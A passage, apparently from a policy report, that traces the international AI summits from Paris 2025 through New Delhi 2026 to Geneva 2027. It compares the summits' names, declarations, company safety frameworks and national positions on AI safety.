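The French organisers put safety in the work track on trust in AI. Two earlier projects were also due around the time of the summit: the scientific report governments had commissioned at Bletchley and the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul. Little of this reached the main stage. CSIS thought the concept of safety had disappeared from the official documents and that leaders had substantially played it down in their speeches.

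### The scientific report and the new institutes

Bengio and around 100 other experts published the first International AI Safety Report about a week before the summit. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said afterwards that they had highlighted how general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. These were the two risks Britain had picked out in 2023, and the leaders in Paris had a new summary of the evidence on both.

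The leaders and organisers in Paris made little use of Bengio's report. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that it was discussed in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of the French non-profit SaferAI, also argues that the organisers sidelined the scientists, and describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The leaders' final statement endorsed a separate scientific panel at the United Nations but did not mention Bengio's report. Governments had asked for the report's findings to help them make policy, but the leaders announced no policy on its main subject.

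France did more for safety outside the summit. On 31 January 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It gave the work to existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria, rather than founding a new organisation. Britain had promoted such institutes at Bletchley and France had endorsed the idea in Seoul, and France set one up even though "safety" had been dropped from the summit's name. China also announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute, although CSIS notes that it works differently from the British and American ones.

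### Which companies met the deadline

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had until 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, to publish their frameworks. By the strictest count, published nine days later by the Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, six of the original 16 had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The other ten included Meta, xAI and Mistral. The watchdog gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

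A looser count, of companies that had published any framework, is more favourable but covers a later date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such companies as of December 2025. Ten were among the original 16. The other two, Nvidia and Magic, had joined the commitments only days before the Paris summit, along with the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

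METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: Mistral, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Mistral's absence is awkward for France, the host. Ministers and executives spent much of the summit promoting the company, which had still not published the framework it had promised to have ready for the meeting.

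The frameworks also differ in content. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine companies said when they would halt a model's release, and eight said when they would halt its development. All the signatories had promised thresholds, so even some of those that published a framework had only partly kept their promise.

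A few people raised these problems in Paris. In *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, Hersey (2025) reports a complaint by Lisa Soder of Interface, a digital policy organisation, that companies used phrases such as "we may decide" about sharing information with governments. She thought the commitments might need a basis in law. Sara Hooker of Cohere, which had signed the pledge, said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and the effects of AI in different languages, while others dealt with "more sci fi, long-term risks". The documents companies produced under the pledge therefore covered different dangers, which makes them hard to compare.

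But the programme left out any follow-up on the companies' frameworks, Campos and Touzet wrote, and CSIS found that no signatory presented one at the event. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participants hastily arranged their own presentations in hotels around Paris. Voluntary promises depend heavily on publicity, so by omitting this follow-up the host gave up one of its few means of pressure. The deadline still had some effect, because several companies published frameworks or joined the commitments shortly before it.

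The frameworks stayed weak after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found that a company combining all its competitors' best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers also thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. By then lawmakers had begun to make such frameworks mandatory, which the summits had not done. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish a framework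 and comply with it.

### The three declarations compared

The table shows how often four terms appear per 1,000 words in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations, with the raw count in brackets. The counts exclude titles and lists of signatories, and include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 |
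| "Safe" or "safety" | 13.2 (15) | 17.6 (12) | 7.5 (6) |
| "Risk" | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) |
| "Innovation" | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.8 (3) |
| "Inclusive" | 5.3 (6) | 2.9 (2) | 5.0 (4) |

The word "safety" appeared most often in the Seoul text, although the summit's name no longer included it, so the names are a poor guide to the texts. The use of "risk" fell steeply at both later summits. In the Paris text, "risk" appears once, in a promise to address the risks of AI to "information integrity", a subject Britain had kept off the Bletchley agenda.

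The word "innovation" appeared slightly less often in Paris than in Seoul. (If "innovative" and "inclusivity" count as well, Seoul has five of each.) Macron talked about speed and investment, but the leaders' statement reads more like a UN development document, with much about digital divides and sustainability.

The Paris statement, unlike those from Bletchley and Seoul, gave AI developers no particular responsibility. At Bletchley, governments wrote that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", according to the UK government's text. In Seoul they recognised "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI". In Paris, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they agreed that enjoying AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", praised the first two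 summits, and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley text, twice in the Seoul text and never in the Paris text.

Governments also missed the target they had set in Seoul, which was to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before Paris. Transformer's *Leaked* published a 30 January draft of the Paris statement and pointed out that the draft did not mention thresholds or say how governments might develop them later. The leaders adopted the draft almost word for word.

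These counts are a rough measure. The Paris text is so short that one extra use of a word raises its rate by 1.3. Words in titles also count as much as words in promises, and a third of the uses of "safety" or "safe" in the Seoul text come from the names of other documents and events. The counts exclude the Seoul ministers' statement, which dealt with severe risks in more detail. Eleven signatories negotiated the Seoul text, while about 60 signed the Paris one, and a larger group may settle for vaguer language whatever the meeting is called. The counts also cannot show whether the new name caused any of the changes.

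### Was it right to play safety down?

Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, thought that leaving catastrophic risks out of the statement was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". This description is close to true of the leaders' statement but too strong for the whole event, since Bengio and others discussed these risks at side events throughout.

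Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems would have the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest, and possibly by 2026 or 2027. He wanted the next summit to deal with democracies' lead in AI, security risks and economic disruption. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. Anthropic stood to gain from this rule because it had published the first such plan in 2023 and would have had less to change than its competitors. But the proposal does address the weakness that the missed deadlines had exposed.

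The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign, complaining of too little action. Max Tegmark, who co-founded it, told the Deccan Herald that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test new systems before release and share the results. He would also have welcomed a deadline for binding international laws. Bouverot had also wanted to get beyond voluntary commitments, so the institute was asking the organisers to extend the summit's focus on "action" to safety.

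Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gave the fullest defence of the change. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argued that politicians had adopted "AI safety" because it was vague. They could use it to discuss practical dangers while placating people who feared human extinction, a fear they neither wanted to endorse nor dared to dismiss. He thought the term's lasting association with machines escaping control distracted governments from real risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, so he was glad that the Paris summit had largely ignored the more speculative fears.

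This is a fair criticism of the word, but it does not justify the Paris statement. Participants at Bletchley had discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks at length, and the leaders in Paris mentioned neither. If the aim was to concentrate on the risks MacCarthy considers real, the new text did worse than the Bletchley discussions on two of the three. He also called loss of control far-fetched without discussing the Apollo Research and Anthropic experiments of late 2024.

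Others thought the old focus was too narrow rather than alarmist. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued that AI would serve workers only if governments broke up corporate power, rewarded uses that make people more productive and strengthened unions. To do this, it said, governments had to stop treating "AI safety" as the heading for all regulation. Yet it too described Paris as a missed opportunity.

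The argument that safety was too narrow a focus would be more convincing if leaders had used the broader agenda to address present harms. They promised observatories to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs, but no protection for the people affected. Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of current harms muted. Paris covered more subjects, as its defenders wanted, but that does not explain why leaders agreed on so little about any of them.

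Some of the critics proposed handling safety separately from other AI issues rather than restoring the old summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that trying to combine AI acceleration, extreme risks and social harms at the next summit would blur separate problems and produce weak results for all of them. He preferred a separate process for safety and security among the countries with the most advanced AI. Campos and Touzet favoured keeping the summits but giving them two tracks, one on frontier AI and another on AI in the public interest.

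### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

China, India and all 27 EU member states signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The list of signatories in Canada's copy of the statement includes 23 of the 29 countries and bodies that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Besides the United States and Britain, the missing ones are Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

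The American government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. The Times, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that the Trump administration objected to the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. According to CSIS, the administration also reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies, diversity and the environment. France had put the phrase in the declaration's title, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, had predicted the problem after reading the leaked draft.

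Ó hÉigeartaigh cites another report in The Times that Washington had demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France rejected the demands about the environment and the United Nations. Existential risk was already absent from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office. American pressure may have helped to keep it out, but the French organisers had their own reasons for doing so.

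Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied following the United States. It said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025).

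Observers disagreed about whether to believe this. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could be a defence of Bletchley's legacy. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* interpreted it as strategic alignment with the United States, along with a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government objected to.

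Britain's complaint about security was accurate, because the leaders' statement contained almost nothing on the subject. Britain also signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not simply copying American objections to green language. But governments often sign weak statements that do them no harm, and Britain probably took the American position into account when it decided not to sign this one.

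There is no report that either government objected to the name "AI Action Summit". In The Spectator's transcript, the American vice-president, JD Vance, recalled that an earlier conference had been named after AI safety and said that his own subject was "AI opportunity". He treated "safety" as shorthand for a cautious approach that his government rejected. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, even though France had dropped the word. Under Biden it had signed declarations at one summit with "safety" in its name and one without, so the change of president explains the decision not to sign far more than the change of name does.

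Britain's refusal to endorse the summit statement may be indirectly connected to the name. PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), summarising Reuters, cites a British government source who was concerned about wording Britain could not amend and noted that Paris had taken a different approach from the 2023 summit. The source was objecting to the agenda that came with "action", and a fuller section on security might have met that objection whatever the summit was called.

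### From "safety" to "security"

On 11 February the British prime minister's spokesman told reporters that the government would continue to support "our AI Safety Institute". Within days the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The official reason, which MacCarthy quotes, was that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

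Most of these are forms of misuse, one of the two dangers Britain had concentrated on at Bletchley. The government was still concerned about the other, loss of control of advanced AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying this "would be catastrophic". MacCarthy reports fears that the institute would pay less attention to biased algorithms, but Britain had already left bias off its summit's agenda in 2023. The new name therefore described the institute's existing priorities fairly well and made them easier to defend to people who associated "safety" with science fiction or regulation.

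The United States moved further from the original idea. CSIS heard widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the international network of institutes, which governments had agreed to create in Seoul, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members chose a name that describes their methods instead of their goal, which is easier for governments that disagree about AI's dangers to accept.

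France had chosen "action" in May 2024, before any of these bodies changed its name and before Trump's election, so it did not take the idea from them. There is little sign that they took it from France either. Britain chose a word about threats, the Americans chose words about standards and industry, and neither cited the summit as a reason. Britain announced its change so soon after the summit that officials had probably been preparing it beforehand.

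France, Britain and the United States seem to have dropped the word "safety" for different reasons. France wanted investment, wider participation and less talk of distant dangers. Britain wanted to emphasise crime and national security, and the new American administration associated safety with regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. France was among the early governments to change, and by inviting Vance it gave the most forceful opponent of "safety" an audience of world leaders. But the American policy he announced was set in Washington.

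## New Delhi, 2026: from "action" to "impact"

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and could have kept the French name. When Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, announced on 11 February 2025 that his country would host the next meeting, he did not give it a name. PMO India's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century* (2025) refers only to "the next AI Summit". Some journalists expected the French name to carry over, as British officials had once expected "safety" to. IANS, for example, headlined its report *India happy to host next AI Action Summit*.

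The Indian government was using a new name by 6 June 2025, when it asked the public for ideas about the "AI Impact Summit 2026". In MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), it promised a "strategic shift, from action to measurable impact".

### Why India chose "impact"

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, gave the clearest explanation of the name in a December 2025 interview, published by CSIS as *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*. He said the organisers had settled on "impact" because Modi had often said that people should look at AI with a positive outlook rather than fear. They had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and to concentrate on what AI could do for human development.

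Bouverot had given much the same reason for dropping "safety" in 2024. Because France had already dropped the word, Krishnan was explaining why India did not bring it back. He did not say what was wrong with "action".

Krishnan did suggest why a hopeful name would suit India. His interviewer cited a survey in which 50 per cent of Americans, but only 19 per cent of Indians, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. He thought one reason was that AI threatens office work more than manual work, and office jobs make up a smaller share of employment in India. Indians also saw the technology as a chance to catch up with richer countries.

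Jitin Prasada, a junior minister in the same ministry, came closer to explaining the move from "action" to "impact" in a speech at the United Nations in New York on 16 December (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Hon'ble Minister of State's Speech on "From Action to Impact"*, 2025). He said that governments had discussed the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley, ethics and inclusion in Seoul, and in Paris how to put principles into practice. In New Delhi they would ask whether AI was improving healthcare, farming, schools and public services. He wanted to judge success by "the number of lives we improve" rather than the number of declarations signed.

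"Action" and "impact" mean different things. A health ministry acts when it buys an AI tool for reading X-rays, but the tool has an impact only if more patients get the right treatment. Still, Prasada's impatience with declarations closely resembles Bouverot's. He was largely continuing the French argument under another name, and France seems to have been content with that. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Shri Jitin Prasada, Union Minister of State addresses and event* (2025), India and France organised the New York event together.

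Officials made the sequence of names look more orderly than it was. Krishnan listed a safety summit, an innovation summit, an action summit and an impact summit, but Seoul's meeting did not have "innovation" in its name. The hosts after Bletchley chose names without a common plan. A government that wants credit for a new direction also has an obvious reason to choose its own word, although neither Krishnan nor Prasada mentioned this.

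### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers presented the agenda in September 2025, according to Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025). Its three guiding principles, called "sutras", were people, planet and progress. IndiaAI's *About the Summit* explains them as AI that respects human dignity and cultural diversity, AI that uses fewer resources and helps protect the environment, and AI that spreads economic growth more widely.

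Seven working groups, called "chakras", came below the sutras. The table lists each group's foreign co-chairs, from *India AI Impact Summit 2026* on Sunil Abraham's website, and its main results, from the final declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Working group | Foreign co-chairs | Results in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Principles for retraining workers; a workforce playbook |
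| Inclusion for social empowerment | Switzerland, Nigeria | A platform for sharing knowledge |
| Safe and trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice; a guidance note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | France | Principles for efficient AI; an infrastructure playbook |
| Science | None listed | A network of scientific institutions |
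| Democratizing AI resources | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |

Much of this agenda came from the Paris summit. The human capital group took up the future of work, and the groups on resources and social good continued the French interest in public-interest AI. France co-chaired the group that dealt with energy use. Science was new as a separate theme, while culture and global governance no longer had their own groups.

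Safety ranked about as high as it had in Paris, where it came under one of five tracks. The word "safe" returned to the title of a working group; the French had called theirs "trust in AI". India was also setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

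The group's organisers wanted to help all countries take part in overseeing AI, including those with few experts or testing tools. They put less emphasis than the Bletchley roundtables had on what the most advanced models might do.

### Access as the main theme

The biggest change from Paris was that India offered its own experience as a model for poorer countries. Over the past decade it has built what officials call digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and documents that both government and business can use. Krishnan said about 98 per cent of Indians have a number in Aadhaar, the biometric identity system.

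Krishnan gave lending as an example of what AI could add. A street vendor usually has no credit history, so a bank cannot easily judge whether she will repay a loan. If her customers pay by phone, she has a record of her income, and an AI system could assess it cheaply enough to make a small loan worthwhile. Krishnan thought this was the most obvious use, but he admitted there weren't many others yet.

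India also had a method for sharing computing power. The government agrees a price with private operators and subsidises the start-ups, researchers and students who use their machines, instead of paying companies to build data centres. According to the Press Information Bureau's February paper, more than 38,000 graphics processors are available for under 100 rupees an hour (roughly a dollar), less than half the usual international price. This is more concrete than the promises of access leaders made in Paris, though a smaller or poorer country may not be able to attract the operators or afford the subsidy.

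The organisers had commercial aims too. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission, as saying that one goal was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". Macron had likewise combined talk of shared benefits with a pitch for French industry. India's interests overlap with those of other developing countries more than France's do, because India has had to make AI work cheaply and in many languages. But countries that bought AI services from India would still depend on a foreign supplier.

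### Who ran the summit and who came

The electronics and technology ministry led the work, whereas in Paris the Foreign Ministry had coordinated the departments. Krishnan described his ministry as primarily a promoter of AI, although it also regulates online services and has cybersecurity responsibilities. At the closing press conference, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the results alongside Prasada, Krishnan and the foreign ministry's spokesman, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026). Other parts of government, including the ministries of power and statistics and the department for people with disabilities, helped run the working groups.

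The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. That is hundreds of times the attendance in Paris, but the figures are hardly comparable because India combined its summit with a trade exhibition of more than 50,000 square metres, which probably drew most of the visitors. About as many countries were represented as in Paris. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced at the summit that Geneva would host in 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

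The leading American developers came despite the emphasis on poorer countries. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta posed for a photograph with Modi. Their companies had good commercial reasons to attend. India was already ChatGPT's second-largest market, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists new Indian offices for Anthropic and OpenAI and an agreement for OpenAI to use Tata Consultancy Services' data centres.

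Indian companies had a larger part in the New Delhi summit than French companies had in Paris. Krishnan expected more than 400 start-ups at the exhibition and hoped they would find customers there. Four Indian companies, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, also joined the summit's company commitments as frontier AI developers. This used "frontier" loosely, since Transformer's article argued that only the United States and China could build frontier models.

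The role of civil society is harder to judge. The Indian government consulted the public eight months before the summit and three months before presenting the agenda, so the responses could have influenced the agenda more than responses to the French consultation did in Paris. The organisers also received more than 700 proposals for events. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues found the same "participation paradox" as in Paris.

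Some researchers had doubts about the whole series. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, described each summit as a "complex tussle" between the host's ambitions and the AI industry. The researchers thought the original vision of a safety summit had become diluted over time and called for an alternative centred on people. AI Now had criticised Bletchley for neglecting present harms, so they were not simply asking for a return to the first summit.

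### What the companies promised

On 19 February the organisers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, among them Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies made two voluntary promises:

- to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity
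- to test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

Both promises address real gaps. A labour ministry can plan retraining better if it knows which tasks people already use AI for. A system that works well in English may give a farmer bad advice in Odia, and Vaishnaw said the language tests were especially important for the Global South.

The two New Delhi commitments required much less of the companies than the Seoul commitments had, since neither could stop the release of a dangerous model. At least one signatory, Anthropic, was already publishing the kind of usage data covered by the first commitment.

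The language tests could help somewhat with safety if companies also checked whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Hindi or Swahili as in English. Singh and colleagues say the aim is to make models more reliable and accessible, and do not mention dangerous requests.

### The investment

Investment was again the largest announced result. Singh and colleagues put the total at more than $200 billion. Vaishnaw claimed over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges alone, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

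As in Paris, some of the money was not new. On 8 February, a week before the summit opened, the Indian government listed plans by Microsoft, Amazon and Google worth 5.65 trillion rupees, or about $60 billion. They included Google's AI centre in Visakhapatnam, which *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* still reported as summit news. It is unclear how much of the $60 billion the organisers counted in their totals.

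The government also set a target of 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026, one of the few results that outsiders can check against a number and a date.

### A declaration without "safety"

The AI Impact Summit Declaration has about 915 words, including section headings. It does not contain "safe", "safety", "risk" or "inclusive", though leaders had still used the last three in Paris. "Innovation" appears four times, once in a heading, which is 4.4 uses per 1,000 words, the same rate as in Seoul.

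Oddly, "inclusive" disappeared even though Krishnan had named inclusion as one of the summit's main goals. Somebody seems to have removed references to inclusion and safety on purpose. In the declaration's section headings, the working group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, the safety group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which is probably what the leaders called the Trusted AI Commons.

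The most likely reason is that India wanted the United States to sign. The New Delhi text avoids most of what the Trump administration had reportedly objected to in Paris. It doesn't use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", or mention existential risk or the United Nations. It discusses the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and AI's growing demand for natural resources. There is no direct evidence that Washington asked for these changes, but India had little reason of its own to avoid "inclusive". In July 2026 an Indian minister told a United Nations meeting that his country wanted an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

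If this is right, the name "impact" had little to do with the missing words. The organisers had been using "safe" and "inclusion" under that name for months. They had also settled nearly all the declaration's wording before delegates arrived in New Delhi, since the 10 February draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final version.

The approach won signatures from 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, according to the official list. Early reports gave a total of 88, but several governments joined after the summit, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed. Of the six Bletchley signatories missing from the Paris statement, only Türkiye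 again did not sign. Nigeria is absent from the list, although it had co-chaired the group on inclusion.

Singh and colleagues see this as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology. That is fair as a claim about diplomacy, but the governments agreed to very little. They used "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. They mostly "take note" of the working groups' results, which in diplomatic language is weaker than endorsing them. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the document closest to the summit's main theme. The declaration also contains no targets, which is striking for a meeting named after measurable impact.

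On advanced AI, the leaders agreed only that it remains important to understand "the potential security aspects". They recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" but did not mention the Seoul commitments.

### Did the summit try to do too much?

Before the summit, some critics predicted a weak result. Transformer wrote that India was trying to be "everything to everyone", with almost every major question about AI on the agenda. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and experts together to discuss AI risks, worried that the work begun at Bletchley would be diluted. He thought a host with seven themes should push one or two of them. Abhishek Singh rejected the criticism and called the agenda "wide and comprehensive".

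He was less convincing about advanced AI. He said the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but also that the discussion had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the risks of later, more capable models. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

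The best defence of the agenda is that it reflected what most governments want from AI. Few of them have companies that build frontier models, and many are short of doctors, teachers and computers. Prasada argued that emerging economies will have most of the world's future AI users, so their needs should shape how the technology develops. For a health minister in such a country, a diagnostic tool that works in local clinics matters more today than a laboratory test for loss of control.

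Some people who work on safety partly agreed. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the safety field had done a poor job of including the Global South. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, made the same complaint and planned to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety in Global South countries. Her project suggests that access and safety need not compete. A country that imports its AI has little control over how developers build it, so it has a strong interest in knowing whether it is safe.

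The need for access therefore justifies a broad agenda, but not silence about the risks of advanced AI. Other safety discussions did take place around the summit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped run an official preparatory event on science and safety in New Delhi, attended by Stuart Russell, Abhishek Singh and staff from Britain's institute. *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, June 2026) disputed the view that India had stopped addressing frontier risks. Balaraman Ravindran had co-chaired the safety group, but little of its work on advanced AI reached the declaration.

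Lucia Velasco, who had helped write the Oxford memo on the future of the series, doubted that one meeting could serve both purposes. She asked why a leading AI power would discuss national security with a country that develops no advanced AI. The memo had proposed two tracks, much like those Campos and Touzet favoured, with the one on advanced AI limited to a small group of leading countries and companies. A small group could speak more frankly, but it would exclude most of the people a serious accident might harm. The companies' record after Seoul also shows that a narrow agenda does not guarantee results.

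One governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, cared more about continuing the summits than about what New Delhi achieved. He said that if something went badly wrong with AI in 2029, governments would be glad to have a summit where they could respond.

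## Geneva, 2027: a summit named after its city

Switzerland plans to hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. The official name, Geneva AI Summit 2027, has no label such as "safety" or "action". The government put its message into a separate theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", which it announced seven weeks after confirming the name. The AI Seoul Summit had no label either, but Britain co-hosted it and brought much of the agenda from Bletchley, whereas the Swiss are making their own choices.

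### From "global AI summit" to "Geneva AI Summit"

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the environment, transport, energy and communications, attended the Bletchley and Paris summits. In Paris he suggested that Geneva could host one in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. India became the 2026 host, so the Swiss aimed for 2027.

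In June 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, announced its intention to host the summit in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), which used the phrase "global AI summit" and said earlier hosts had met to discuss AI's "opportunities and risks". The Council wanted to help shape the debate on governance, strengthen Switzerland's position as a research hub, and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. Seven months later, it announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had secured the funding, but it gave no theme.

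Swiss officials had practical reasons to wait. The departments for communications (UVEK) and foreign affairs (EDA) explained them in internal drafts from 2025 that the government later released on request (UVEK and EDA, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, 2026). The current host has a say in who comes next, and in December 2025 India had not yet officially approved Switzerland. Other countries also wanted the 2027 summit. Officials thought it too early to fix the topics because AI was changing so fast that their choices might be out of date within months. They also wanted to see what happened in New Delhi first.

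India agreed in February 2026, and Swiss officials confirmed the name in June. Katharina Frey, a senior adviser on AI at the foreign ministry, explained that "Geneva AI Summit" "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), which also mentions inclusivity as a reason.

Frey may have meant only that the name was neutral between countries, in keeping with a long Swiss tradition, but she did not specify. The earlier labels had also come to suggest a side in the argument about AI. JD Vance had treated "safety" as shorthand for excessive caution, and critics of the Paris summit had taken "action" to mean hurrying. A host that hopes to bring together governments with opposing views has good reason to avoid both words.

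Alternatively, the plain name may simply be a working title that nobody replaced. Officials were already using the German equivalent of "AI Summit Geneva 2027" in a brochure for sponsors before the New Delhi summit. Even Rösti did not use the name consistently. On 8 July he told an audience in Geneva that Switzerland would host "the next World Summit on AI", according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026).

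The name also promotes the city, which suits one of the government's main aims. In their drafts, UVEK and EDA worried that Geneva was losing its place in digital diplomacy. UN headquarters wanted to move some of this work to New York, Gulf and European countries were trying to attract international organisations, and American policy was shrinking the UN's offices around the world. Officials hoped a successful summit would help Geneva keep its role.

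### Two priorities

On 12 August 2026 the Federal Council (2026) announced the summit's theme and two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone, and encouraging its "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), which manages the project, calls the priorities complementary and says in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the framework is meant to stay open to new developments.

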